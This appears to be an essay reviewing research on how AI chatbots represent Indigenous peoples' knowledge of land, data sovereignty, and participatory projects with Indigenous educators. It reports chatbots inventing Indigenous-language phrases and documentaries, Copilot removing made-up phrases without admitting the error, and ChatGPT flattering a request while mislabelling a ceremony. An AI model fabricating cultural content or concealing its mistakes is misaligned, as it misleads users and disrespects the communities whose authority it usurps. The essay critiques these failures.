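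When a question did not mention Indigenous people, their perspectives almost disappeared from the answer. Answers about industry and the military also differed greatly depending on how the question was worded.

| Question, shortened | What the answers mostly stressed |
|---|---|
| Who is most responsible for obstructing climate action? | Oil, energy and forestry companies as culprits |
| Tell us about the responsibility of the Finnish forest industry | Progress towards sustainable forestry |
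| How does NATO's growing presence undermine Indigenous peoples' security? | Military use of land, and local voices ignored |
| How does it improve their security? | Better infrastructure, health care and communications (ChatGPT and Mistral) |

ChatGPT's answer on forestry presented Finland as a recognised pioneer in sustainability. An English answer from Mistral's chatbot described forestry firms as cooperating closely with landowners, nearby communities and the Sámi. Sámi reindeer herders have long contested logging on their grazing land, so the answer alone would mislead a reader about the relationship. The same chatbot's answer on Norwegian oil took a careful version of the resource view, describing responsibility as also being about how the country uses its wealth and protects the environment for future generations.

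Pelevina and Mervaala see greenwashing in some of these answers and think that naming an industry steers a chatbot towards company websites. The wording of their question may also have contributed. In English, "responsibility" can mean blame or good conduct, but the Finnish (*vastuullisuus*) and Swedish (*ansvarstagande*) words they used lean towards good conduct, so they had partly asked for a favourable account. A better answer would still have included the criticisms, which the same chatbots had produced in August.

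The answers to the two NATO questions had a similar weakness. ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot accepted each question's premise, so two people who asked in opposite ways whether soldiers make herders safer would come away with opposite impressions, even though this is largely a question of fact. DeepSeek remained critical of NATO, in line with the Chinese government's position.

Language had less regular effects. ChatGPT and DeepSeek misread the Finnish term for climate obstructionism as obstructing climate change itself, almost the reverse of its meaning, until the researchers added the English term in brackets. Mistral's chatbot was more critical in English than in the other languages when asked about Shell's history in the region. The researchers did not count how often each kind of answer occurred, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between attempts.

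Some answers about climate obstruction listed Indigenous peoples alongside oil companies. A bulleted list gives both the same weight, although a herding community that opposes a project on its pasture has far less power over climate policy than an oil company.

### Who may welcome people to Country

An answer can also be wrong about who has authority over a place. At many public events in Australia, the Traditional Owners give a Welcome to Country, which greets visitors to their land. An Elder often speaks for them, but they may authorise someone else. Anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, which recognises whose Country the speaker is on. Poelina gave one when she acknowledged the Jugun and Yawuru people of Broome.

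Australian teachers must include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures in their lessons, but many worry about getting the protocols wrong. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues therefore gave ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot prompts that imitated teachers with different levels of knowledge. They described the results in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (The Point, Australia Institute, 3 December 2025).

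The researchers asked ChatGPT and Copilot for a Welcome to Country. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then wrote guidance for an Acknowledgement and kept calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference between the two but then, without being asked, added made-up phrases in an Indigenous language. When they challenged it, Copilot removed the phrases without admitting the breach of protocol.

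ChatGPT's mistake was partly factual, because it gave one ceremony the name of another. But only the people whose land it is can give a Welcome. A teacher who read out ChatGPT's text under that name would be taking their place, like a dinner guest welcoming everyone to somebody else's house, even if every sentence in the speech were true and polite.

Copilot described the authority correctly but then overstepped it. A people should decide how to word a greeting in its own language, and a teacher who doesn't speak that language can't recognize an invented phrase. *AI generating fake Indigenous content*, a summary of a CBC report in the student newspaper The Cascade, says that AI can also invent words in Halq'eméylem, a language of British Columbia.

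Schools can use AI to help write land acknowledgments while respecting the local Nations' authority over the wording. *Can AI help us write land acknowledgments*, a lesson plan from the B.C. Ministry of Education and Child Care, has a class and its teacher question an AI tool together. It directs teachers to their school district's website for wording that the local Nations have approved.

ChatGPT does not always make the mistake it made in the test. According to Alterator and colleagues, its answer may instead include a warning that only an Elder can deliver a Welcome, along with a template for an Acknowledgement. They object to the template too, because an Acknowledgement should be personal. This is a smaller fault, since a teacher can rewrite the template, whereas rewriting a Welcome would not entitle her to deliver it. Alterator and colleagues don't report the model versions or the number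 of prompts, so the test shows that these errors happen but not how often.

The chatbots also did badly on lesson plans. When asked for a physics lesson with Indigenous perspectives, ChatGPT suggested comparing those perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as if Indigenous knowledge could not be scientific. It also invented documentaries about Indigenous Australians in the Second World War and suggested ways to find them. When the researchers checked the answers against published guides for choosing Indigenous teaching resources, the answers failed basic requirements such as naming the people who hold the knowledge. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, which describes the academic paper behind the test, also reports that the tools often separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians.

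### Shrines, parks and restoration

A chatbot can recommend the right books about a sacred place without explaining how to behave there. For *What AI Cannot Know* (2026), two researchers each asked ChatGPT-5.4 how to learn about Uyghur mazars, which are shrines in China's Xinjiang region, often at the tombs of saints. The landscape around a shrine can also be sacred. Both answers named Rian Thum and Rahile Dawut, scholars the researchers themselves rely on, so ChatGPT gave a newcomer a good starting point.

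One of the researchers, who is Uyghur, noticed that the answers contained no cultural protocols. For example, large festivals take place only at certain times of year, some shrines belong to particular religious orders, and some are only for men or only for women. The answers included no question about whether the user was Uyghur or an outsider, although some of this knowledge is not for everyone.

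The researchers also object that ChatGPT did not suggest a pilgrimage, since they believe people can learn some things only at the shrine. No written answer could supply that knowledge, so its absence is a poor way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The complaint about missing protocols is fairer, because ChatGPT could have told the user in one sentence to ask before visiting. The test used one broad question and two answers, so it also can't show what ChatGPT would have said to someone planning a trip.

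In *Why AI can't write history*, a writer who has published a book about Yellowstone corrects a draft about the park's history from a website provider's AI tool. The draft described the Crow, Blackfeet and Shoshone as bison hunters who roamed the area, "living in harmony" with its natural wonders. According to the writer, the only people who lived there all year were the Tukudika, Shoshone bands known as "sheep eaters", who hunted bighorn sheep more than bison and did not use horses in the steep terrain.

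The draft's description of people roaming implies that they had no home to lose, which makes it easier to imagine the park as empty wilderness, the story Cronon criticised. "Living in harmony" adds the flattering stereotype of Indigenous people as natural conservationists. The example is evidence that this kind of error occurs, but not of how the leading models would describe Yellowstone, because the tool was not one of the main public chatbots.

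In an older and much larger study, published in 2024, CSIRO asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration, 1,000 times each. Only 2% of the answers drew on the restoration experience of Indigenous peoples and local communities, while more than two-thirds relied on the expertise of male academics at American universities. Trees made up almost 92% of the plants mentioned, and the answers largely ignored grasslands and savannas. Someone who followed this advice might plant trees on grassland like the kind April Bright's people keep healthy by burning. The 30,000 answers are much stronger evidence of a consistent omission than the smaller tests provide, but they came from a version of ChatGPT from before 2025.

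### When specialists disagree

The result of a check also depends on who does it. *Mod-Guide* (2026), a study of how language models could help moderate online speech, includes a remark by a Bengali user in Bangladesh that people who want the army out of the hills "don't know much". GPT-4 judged the remark neither hurtful nor culturally insensitive. An expert from an Indigenous community, who had worked with people in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, objected that this judgment ignored what Indigenous people there had experienced. Someone who had never lived near an army camp might have agreed with GPT-4. The expert's background is a reason to take the objection seriously, but one person's view doesn't show how many others in the hills share it.

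Specialists can also dispute simple factual claims. In *What AI Cannot Know*, the researchers also asked ChatGPT why their tomatoes were so small. It replied that tomatoes need at least six to eight hours of direct sun a day. The researcher from a farming family called this an underestimate and said tomatoes regularly need 10 to 14 hours. Gardening guides commonly give the same figure as ChatGPT, so the correction is open to question. The researchers' other criticism, that ChatGPT never asked where the plants were growing, is stronger.

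More experts may not produce agreement on contested subjects. Dragomir and colleagues concede that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently, especially on topics such as West Papua. Indigenous people also disagree about AI. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, accept that the risks are real but challenge the idea that ancient cultures must be static. Woolagoodja is a Dambimangari Traditional Owner from the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. Their view is compatible with the teachers' test, because a people may welcome a tool for its own oral knowledge and still object when Copilot gives a stranger made-up words.

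Research in this area is also thin. In November 2025, *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* reported that a systematic search had found no peer-reviewed studies of what generative AI in higher education means for Indigenous communities. Companies have since replaced or updated the models in these checks, so some of the errors may be gone. Anyone can ask a current chatbot for a Welcome to Country and see whether it explains who may give one. If it offers a greeting in the local language, the Traditional Owners of that place are the people to ask about the wording, because neither the chatbot nor an expert from elsewhere has the authority to approve it.

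## Why some knowledge of land is missing from models

Many of the faults that specialists found in chatbots' answers were omissions, such as leaving out the customs that visitors to Uyghur shrines must follow. Training may teach a model to omit things it has read, but often the knowledge was never in the text that developers collect. Sometimes it is missing by accident, and more data could fill the gap. In other cases, the people who hold the knowledge have decided not to share it with outsiders.

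### From a spring to a training set

In the invented example of a proposed lithium mine, suppose an old woman at the nearby spring teaches her niece which pool to leave alone once a certain tree has flowered. A model can learn this only if someone writes it down, someone puts the text online, and a developer collects it.

The woman gives the lesson aloud to the person who needs it, so she may never write it down. Even if she wanted it on Wikipedia, a common source of training text, an editor could not add it on her word alone. Wikipedia requires independent, published sources, but Elders often hold knowledge that nobody has published, according to *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (2026), an article by Terri Janke and Company, an Australian law firm that works on Indigenous cultural rights.

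A lesson given at a spring may refer to "this pool" or "that tree", and someone reading a transcript can't tell which pool or tree is meant. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, a position paper that draws on earlier scholarship and reports no experiment. They write that language technology relies on statistics about which words occur together, and so assumes that text keeps its meaning outside its original setting. In many Indigenous traditions, meaning is tied to particular land and people's relations with it, and what a statement means depends on who makes it, where and when. Some communities regard the language itself as coming from the land. On this account, a model could have every word of the lesson and still miss part of its meaning.

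It is hard to dispute that a transcript loses some meaning, although a note of the place, season and speaker would restore part of it. The claim that only direct contact with people can convey such meaning is harder to accept, because it would also apply to books, and Kwaymullina's essay plainly teaches strangers something about the Law. A model may be able to learn about a people's relationship with a spring as a reader does, but it would still lack what the niece has, including the standing to act on the lesson.

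Language is another obstacle. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people, but it made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Smart and colleagues add that many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no official writing system. This particularly affects knowledge of land, because much of it is hard to translate. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students' skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted their knowledge of local birds and plant uses. Most Indigenous names for plants and animals there have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, a language used across the country. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* reports that three-quarters of medicinal plant uses are known in only one language. If the tree at the spring has a name only in the old woman's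 language, a model trained mostly on English may be unable to connect her lesson with any species.

The people who write such knowledge down are often outsiders. The University of British Columbia's *AI Reflections* (2025) explains that researchers, governments and churches collected information about Indigenous peoples without their consent, and that institutions later published and digitised much of it, so AI developers can now scrape it from the web. Terri Janke and Company give the example of a 1940s book about a museum object. Its author may have got the object's name wrong, misunderstood its purpose and left out the Country it came from, but the book still counts as a published source, even though an Elder's knowledge does not.

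Outsiders' records are numerous and have some value. *The forest of knowledge under global change* draws on 76,390 published reports about native plants in the Amazon, and 57% of these come from 156 Indigenous languages. A model may therefore contain many facts about useful plants but no record of who taught those facts to the researcher, or on what conditions.

Finally, families may not want their knowledge of land to be shared. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project to record Aboriginal speakers, partly through yarning, a relaxed form of conversation and storytelling. Before anyone else receives the recordings, Indigenous research assistants will check them and erase culturally unsafe material, including stories of specific people and places. A model trained on what remains could get better at understanding Aboriginal speakers while,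 by design, learning almost nothing about their Country.

### Attempts to measure the gap

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much knowledge of land is missing from models, and knowledge that people have never written down would be hard to count. Researchers have instead measured how well models handle cultures with strong oral traditions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) presents a test for Igbo, a language with about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. The test scores the quality of a model's language separately from its faithfulness to what the community knows, so it can detect when a model writes fluent Igbo but knows little about Igbo life.

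Asking in the local language can make a model's output less faithful to a tradition. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared English prompts with prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, using an epic from Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Output was less faithful with the Indian-language prompts, by as much as 27 percentage points for the Rajasthani and Bengali material.

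A model's weak command of a language may hide what it knows in that language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by comparing questions about a particular culture with other questions, each in English and in the local language. Suppose, with invented figures, that switching to the local language lowers a model's score by 20 points on general questions but only 5 on questions about local life. The score on local questions is then 15 points higher than the model's poor grasp of the language would predict. The researchers used a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the AI's ability and the question's difficulty. They found such an advantage for the local language in nearly all their combinations of place and AI model.

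Neither study is about land. Their findings are compatible because imitating one lightly documented tradition is harder than answering a question about local life. Better language skills might help a model use knowledge it already has in Tamil or Hindi, but they can't supply a lesson that was never in its training text.

### More text as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to collect more Indigenous text and speech, because missing data causes errors. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening tool trained only on data from Chinese clinics. It wrongly flagged many Aboriginal patients as having disease, probably because of differences in retinal pigment. Copilot made up phrases in an Aboriginal language, which a chatbot trained on more of that language might be less likely to do.

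Anne Torill Nordsletta of the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, quoted by Spotted Elk in ICT News, argues that besides adopting safeguards, AI developers must make sure their data represents Indigenous peoples. If these peoples are left out, a model will still describe their rivers, using whatever other text it was trained on. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) proposes using speech as a source, because many communities hold most of their knowledge in spoken form.

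People who hand over knowledge usually lose control of it. Once a recording is in a public dataset, anyone can copy it, and the people who shared it can no longer set conditions or change their minds. Restricted knowledge may reach people who should not have it, and sacred places may get uninvited visitors. Others may also profit from the material. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, points out in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) that people who upload material to Google's services give the company the right to make derivative works from it. That could include using it to train software that Google then sells, perhaps to the same community.

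Text taken from the web may not be good data. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethical Question* that what worked for English does not transfer to Indigenous languages. Web pages in these languages often don't follow the current standard language, and the people who feed them into models can't read them. The web also contains a growing amount of model-generated text, so a developer who scrapes more of it could train the next model on phrases that Copilot made up.

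A University of Melbourne group that includes Vidanaarachchi reviewed 53 academic studies published between 2012 and 2023 and found that AI can help communities keep and use knowledge but can also entrench old biases. In one helpful project they describe, researchers working with the Amah Mutsun Tribal Band in California use machine learning to map plants that matter to the tribe's cultural revival. An algorithm in New Zealand, however, referred Māori children to protection services far more often than actual cases justified.

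The review by Vidanaarachchi and colleagues can contain little about chatbots, because it stops in 2023 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its examples are mostly about medical tools, public services and mapping, so they are better evidence for a general point about unsuitable data than for any claim about how assistants describe land. The review concludes that developers should design systems with communities before deploying them, and should recognise and pay for the knowledge they use.

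People who argue for more text mostly want better text, and those who object are mostly concerned about text being taken without permission. A community that supplies material on its own terms could satisfy both. Smart and colleagues add that a community may have other priorities, such as affordable internet or fonts that can display its language. The conflict is sharper when a community refuses, because someone then has to accept that the gap in the model will remain.

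### Indigenous data sovereignty and CARE

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their peoples, lands and knowledge. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, contrast it with the usual rule, under which data falls under the law of the country where it is stored. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the family's own law would still apply to a recording from the spring stored on a server in Virginia. Some groups also want their own servers. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports that a body set up by iwi leaders is launching a storage network, independent of government, for Māori organisations.

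In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which set out goals for such governance. The table applies them to a company that wants recordings made at the spring.

| Principle | What the company would have to answer |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | What do the families gain from the model? |
| Authority to control | Can they set conditions, refuse, or withdraw a recording later? |
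| Responsibility | How will the company account to them for what it does with the recordings? |
| Ethics | Does their own judgement of what is harmful count, including for future uses? |

CARE supplements an older set of principles called FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR's aims are mainly technical, and it does not require data to be open to everyone, so the two sets can work together. In practice, a university has to know what data it holds before it can ask permission to use them, and Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities cannot track the Māori research data they hold.

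The limits of Māori claims to authority over data are harder to settle. Māori data usually includes data about environments in which Māori have rights or interests. That could cover a council's pollution readings from a river, which swimmers and farmers downstream also need. CARE supports Māori authority over such data but provides no way to settle a conflict with the public, or between two peoples with ties to the same river. CARE is also not law, so Vidanaarachchi and colleagues want regulators to make it binding.

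### A licence and a demand for deletion

Te Hiku Media belongs to five iwi in New Zealand's Far North and holds a large archive of Māori speech. When it asked the public for more recordings to train speech software, it received hundreds of hours within ten days, according to The Spinoff, and then had to fend off corporations that wanted access. It responded with the Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku describes itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner. Under the licence, Māori custom governs how people use the data and the tools made from it, and any benefit goes back to the source.

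Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes the terms for outside developers who want to connect their software to Te Hiku's language tools. They must sign a legally binding agreement that forbids them to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build collections of Māori text and speech. A developer could therefore use the tools to process a user's speech, but could not collect Māori recordings to train a rival system.

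Te Hiku argues that free release would mainly benefit others, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology. Advocates of open-source software might object that free release would help more people. Te Hiku's argument is reasonable while computing power and engineers are so unevenly spread, but it is weaker for small Indigenous groups elsewhere that could use the same tools and also have to ask permission.

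Guarding knowledge can also harm the people it belongs to. Te Hiku acknowledges that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes keep knowledge from their own members, which stops them passing it on. About 84% of its five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so Te Hiku put its archive on a platform it runs itself. Te Hiku wrote the licence for language, but it could also cover knowledge of land, because a New Zealand government lab now uses it by default for any content that is Māori knowledge (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*).

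A contract does not bind people who never signed it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes online resources for a family of Indigenous languages in North America, has strict rules against mining its data without permission. But *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the project found improperly extracted data and demanded that AI repositories delete it.

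Deleting data from a repository prevents new downloads, but it doesn't remove copies people have already made or change models already trained on them. The dictionaries were exposed to scraping because they were online for people to use. A dictionary project can put its pages behind a login, which makes them harder for learners to reach, or leave them open and watch for scrapers.

### Finding knowledge that is already public

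Azin and colleagues wanted to use published material without collecting anything new. Their software, IKTRACE, finds passages about Indigenous knowledge in academic writing and sorts them for communities to review. Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic helped create its nine categories, beginning at a workshop on muskoxen in January 2024. The categories include land and environment, food, governance, and the people who hold knowledge. The partners insisted that data sovereignty also covers how others portray them in writing.

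The researchers ran the software on 417 public articles and reports about the Canadian Arctic, totaling about 31,000 pages, using three methods. One method found more than 100,000 names and terms, such as those of communities and territories. An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87% of those.

Another method compared whole sentences with categories by meaning. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, **s**, and averages the lists for a category's sample terms to get another, **c**. It then calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

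similarity = (**s** · **c**) / (|**s**| × |**c**|)

A score of 1 means exactly the same direction. The software kept sentences that scored above 0.5, which gave more than 6,500 matches. Three experts checked 105 of them, judged 82 (78%) useful to communities, and found 68 (65%) in the right category. For the last method, a language model extracted over 64,000 items, including details such as traditional territories and Inuit law. The researchers noticed that some of the relationships were invented or misattributed.

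The 95% figure is evidence that software can recognise a mention of an Elder or a territory. It doesn't measure whether the report describes the Elder's knowledge correctly, or how many mentions the software missed. Sorting whole sentences was much less reliable, with about one in three put in the wrong category. The reviewers were researchers, and community members have yet to check the results. Their review matters because communities may not have approved the sharing of everything in a public report. Some of the reports date from 1990, and Terri Janke and Company warn that sharing material may be legal but still culturally inappropriate.

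IKTRACE deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. Azin and colleagues hope that future AI systems will defer to sources that a community has approved and credit them. Such a system would still have gaps, many of them because the community chose not to share that knowledge.

### When a good answer declines

Suppose the hiker asks an assistant for the sacred story of the spring. The assistant could repeat a version from an old ethnography or make up a plausible one. It could also reply that the story belongs to the families responsible for the spring, that it has no information on whether they share it with visitors, and that the hiker can ask their representative body. If the story is restricted, the last answer is best, even though it reveals the least about the story.

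In *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a paper on missing and murdered Indigenous people, the researchers chose not to analyse pages in Indigenous languages and told readers so. They call this the right of refusal, and hold that academics should not share or scrutinise some sacred knowledge. Stating the omission openly keeps readers from mistaking it for an absence of knowledge.

The objection to an answer like this is that it leaves the default framing in place. The hiker asked about the spring, got no story, and will think of the spring in terms of what the model does supply, probably walking tracks and water levels. Over millions of conversations, Country would become the subject that assistants decline to discuss. The mining company's own assistant could also say "please ask the Elders" to politely avoid discussing the spring at all.

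However, a model that withholds a story can still provide the framing. Without revealing anything restricted, it can explain whose Country the spring is on, that they have a duty to look after it, and that pumping from the aquifer could affect that duty. For the general idea of Country, it can draw on and credit work that Aboriginal authors such as Graham and Condie have chosen to publish. From this answer, the hiker learns that the spring has people and Law, whereas a bare refusal would leave him with the default framing.

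The reply works only if the model declines in the right cases. If it treated everything Indigenous as secret, it would hide public history, treaty rights and the work of living authors. The hiker also needs a clear answer about whether the water is safe to drink. Labels could help with the difficult cases. Kukutai describes these as digital tags that communities attach to material in public collections to set conditions for its use. The Passamaquoddy, for example, have labelled recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but a developer could train a model to follow them.

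Sending people to the knowledge holders also gives those holders work. A small Aboriginal corporation could receive thousands of questions from strangers, and an assistant might send people to the wrong group. If the niece now lives in a distant city, she might get the same referral as the hiker because a model can't verify who she is, though she would at least know whom to call.

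## What projects with Indigenous and other communities have found

Before an assistant starts referring users to a people's representative body, its developer could ask that people what they want from the assistant. Involving affected people in deciding how a model should behave or how to judge it is called participatory alignment. The power it gives them varies widely. In consultation, they give their views and somebody else decides. In shared design, they help make a tool or a test. With control, they decide whether anyone builds it at all and on what terms, as Te Hiku Media does with its recordings.

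Most of these projects were about teaching, trust or how a chatbot behaves in general, and land came up along the way.

### A pineapple sum on Oʻahu

The most detailed work comes from Hawaiʻi. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. One school has a Kaiapuni programme, in which children learn through ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi, the Hawaiian language. All public schools in the state must include Hawaiian language and culture, and the state encourages teachers to use AI. Fifteen of the 22 educators already used AI in their teaching, and about 40% had used it for work involving Hawaiian culture.

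Much of that teaching starts from ʻāina, a word that is often translated as "land" but means "that which sustains us". It includes the people, culture and creatures of a place as well as the ground. It resembles Country in Aboriginal English, though the two words belong to different peoples with different laws. Hawaiians call the duty to care for the land *mālama ʻāina*.

At each workshop, the researchers asked teachers about their worries and then showed them three real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini: an answer about Captain James Cook, some pictures, and a maths puzzle for fifth graders in Honolulu. In the puzzle, friends pick pineapples on a farm. Malia picks four more than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. The puzzle has no whole-number answer, because if Kai picked *k* pineapples, then 5*k* + 4 = 28 and *k* = 4.8.

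Most of the teachers found the setting offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of the colonisation of Hawaiʻi. The puzzle uses pineapples as cheerful local colour, but many Hawaiians associate them with the loss of their land. A group of mostly foreign businessmen overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani in 1893, while American marines were ashore in Honolulu, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Pineapples became a major industry over the following decades. James Dole, whose cousin led the government after the overthrow, founded the best-known company, which bought nearly all of the island of Lānaʻi in 1922 for a plantation.

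Teachers in one workshop said that pineapples "don't represent us at all" and that they would rather have *kalo*, or taro. Taro is also a crop, but in a well-known Hawaiian account it is kin too, because the first taro plant grew from the buried elder brother of the Hawaiian people's ancestor.

Some teachers in another workshop disagreed, saying of the puzzle that they "don't see it being biased". Zhao and colleagues connect this with differences in cultural knowledge, since many of the state's teachers have recently moved from the mainland. They may be right, as teachers in the same workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, which one of the AI pictures misrepresented. But teachers who know the history may still react differently. Plantation companies brought workers from Japan, the Philippines and elsewhere, and a teacher whose grandparents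 picked pineapples for a living might see the fruit as part of the family's story.

### What worried the teachers

The researchers grouped the worries about culture under five headings.

| Concern | An example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| False statements | ChatGPT mixed up two stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun |
| Shallow references | Pictures of Hawaiʻi always included people in hula skirts |
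| A Western version of history | The American government comes "to save the day", without the queen's side |
| Too little diversity | All the children in a classroom looked Polynesian |
| Culture as a thing of the past | A picture of a *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, came out as an old-fashioned line drawing |

The fishing picture is the most relevant to people's relationship with land and water. If a model shows the practice only as history, a child may conclude that nobody has that relationship with the shore any more. The model produced a modern picture when the teachers changed the prompt, but not by default.

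According to the answer about Cook, Hawaiians welcomed him at first, tensions grew, and the visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It left out that he had tried to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of people. The example imitates classroom products that let children chat with a historical figure. A convincing Cook might well boast about his navigation, but a child who hears only his account needs another source for the rest of the history.

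Adding Hawaiian people to every picture might address the complaint about Western history, but it would produce even more classrooms that look nothing like the real ones. One teacher guessed that about 30% of the children at the school were white.

### Tracing who taught the author

The teachers then designed tools for auditing, which means checking a system's output for harm. In two workshops they sketched as many ideas as they could in eight to ten minutes. In the other two, small groups took an earlier idea and drew a storyboard of a teacher using it.

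The most distinctive idea from teachers in the Kaiapuni programme was to trace the genealogy of a source: who wrote it, who that person's *kumu* (teacher) was, and who had taught the kumu. "You're always going back to who was their teacher," one said. An ordinary citation lets a reader check whether the source supports a statement. The teachers said this was not enough for a proverb or a *moʻolelo* (traditional story), because people who learned from different teachers explain it differently, and there is often no single correct version to check against.

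Suppose a chatbot explains a proverb about a stream. The tool would search for sources related to the explanation and show each author's name and line of teachers. A user who recognises a family known for its knowledge of that valley has a reason to trust the explanation. If the line stops at a mainland publisher, the user may want to ask somebody else. This would also help with the spring in the mine example, where authority also depends on who a person is and who taught them.

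The tool would be hard to build. Finding a text that resembles an answer is easier than finding the text that led the model to give it, so the tool might display an excellent lineage for a source the model never used. Many teachers of oral knowledge appear in no database, so somebody would have to add them and somebody would have to decide who may do so. A good lineage also doesn't guarantee a correct statement, because a respected teacher's student can make mistakes.

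Kaiapuni teachers, who are among the people best placed to supply the material, said they were afraid to share their lessons online because people hostile to Hawaiians might use them against the culture. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping any collection of this material on local machines, in line with Indigenous data sovereignty.

Other teachers wanted a small chart of the perspectives in an answer, including the missing ones. This resembles a test of Overton pluralism and has a similar difficulty. Software can look for a view that somebody has named, but it has no complete list of the views an answer might have left out. The researchers add that the chart could do harm if it presented the suppression of Hawaiian history as one perspective among several. An answer should state Cook's attempt to kidnap a chief as a fact, whatever balance the chart shows.

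One workshop asked for bright warnings on doubtful passages and a way for pupils to flag passages they found biased and name the kind of bias. This is the easiest of the tools to build. It would also teach children to question what they read, though somebody must still decide whose warnings to trust. The researchers combined the ideas in a design for a browser extension that would let less experienced teachers pass a doubtful answer to someone who knows more.

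They had planned to build one auditing tool for educators across Hawaiʻi. After the workshops, they decided that a general tool would erase local differences in the knowledge it was supposed to protect. The teachers also disagreed about who should run such a tool. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

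### Interviews with kumu

An earlier study, *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues, 2025), found similar complaints and describes what happened when teachers tried to steer a model. The researchers surveyed 15 kumu at public schools with Kaiapuni programmes and interviewed four. The subject was computer science, which the state was about to require in every school.

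One of the four, a librarian, complained that AI tools relied on phrases like "in the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i". That phrase describes nature as a visitor might see it, as scenery without residents, and is closer to the wilderness ideal than to ʻāina. "'Āina is connected to the culture," the librarian said. "You can't separate them." The pineapple puzzle, in contrast, presents land as a farm with a crop to count. Two outputs can't establish a default framing, but they suggest how a model could alternate between the resource view and the wilderness ideal while missing the view the teachers work from.

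A technology teacher got better results by asking for an answer "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", meaning a Hawaiian way of knowing. This is a small piece of evidence for steerable pluralism. But the teacher thought it strange that a request for Hawaiian language still produced a Western point of view, and said, "It shouldn't have to be requested separately." A third interviewee had less success. When she asked the tool to be more specific, she said, "it kind of just moves the words around". She also said that ChatGPT presented colonisation in a positive light. The librarian, too, had to push hard to get Hawaiian terms. These accounts describe models from 2025 or earlier, and four interviews are too few to show how often such a request works.

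The remaining interviewee teaches in a rural town on Maui and uses stories about that town, because the children respond to them best. He learns the stories from his wife, who grew up there. On field trips, a pupil's uncle or auntie sometimes tells the story.

The survey found less hostility than the title suggests. Asked to describe their feelings about AI in up to three words, seven of the 15 respondents gave answers that were positive overall, and three gave negative ones. The most common words were "scared" and "interested". The teachers have good reason to want a tool that works. Fourteen said that finding culturally relevant computer science material in Hawaiian was very or extremely challenging, and one interviewee and her colleagues had spent about six weeks making a set of lessons.

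### An imagined AI Elder

In Australia, Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell, Indigenous researchers at Macquarie University, asked what AI should not do, even if it worked well. They lead a project on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people's experience of AI. In *Relational Futures*, they report initial findings from an online survey with 36 respondents and yarning circles with 22 participants.

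*'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes how researchers used AI to make a picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. Participants responded bluntly, asking whom this Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community.

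Better data would not answer these questions, because they are about standing. Carlson and Worrell write that people trust Elders because Elders have kept up relationships and responsibilities over time, and because a community can hold them to account. If an Elder gives bad advice about a spring, the families there know whom to confront, but if an AI Elder gave it, they could at most complain to a company. Being wrong would have no consequences for the model, and it "can't stand in connection to Country or community".

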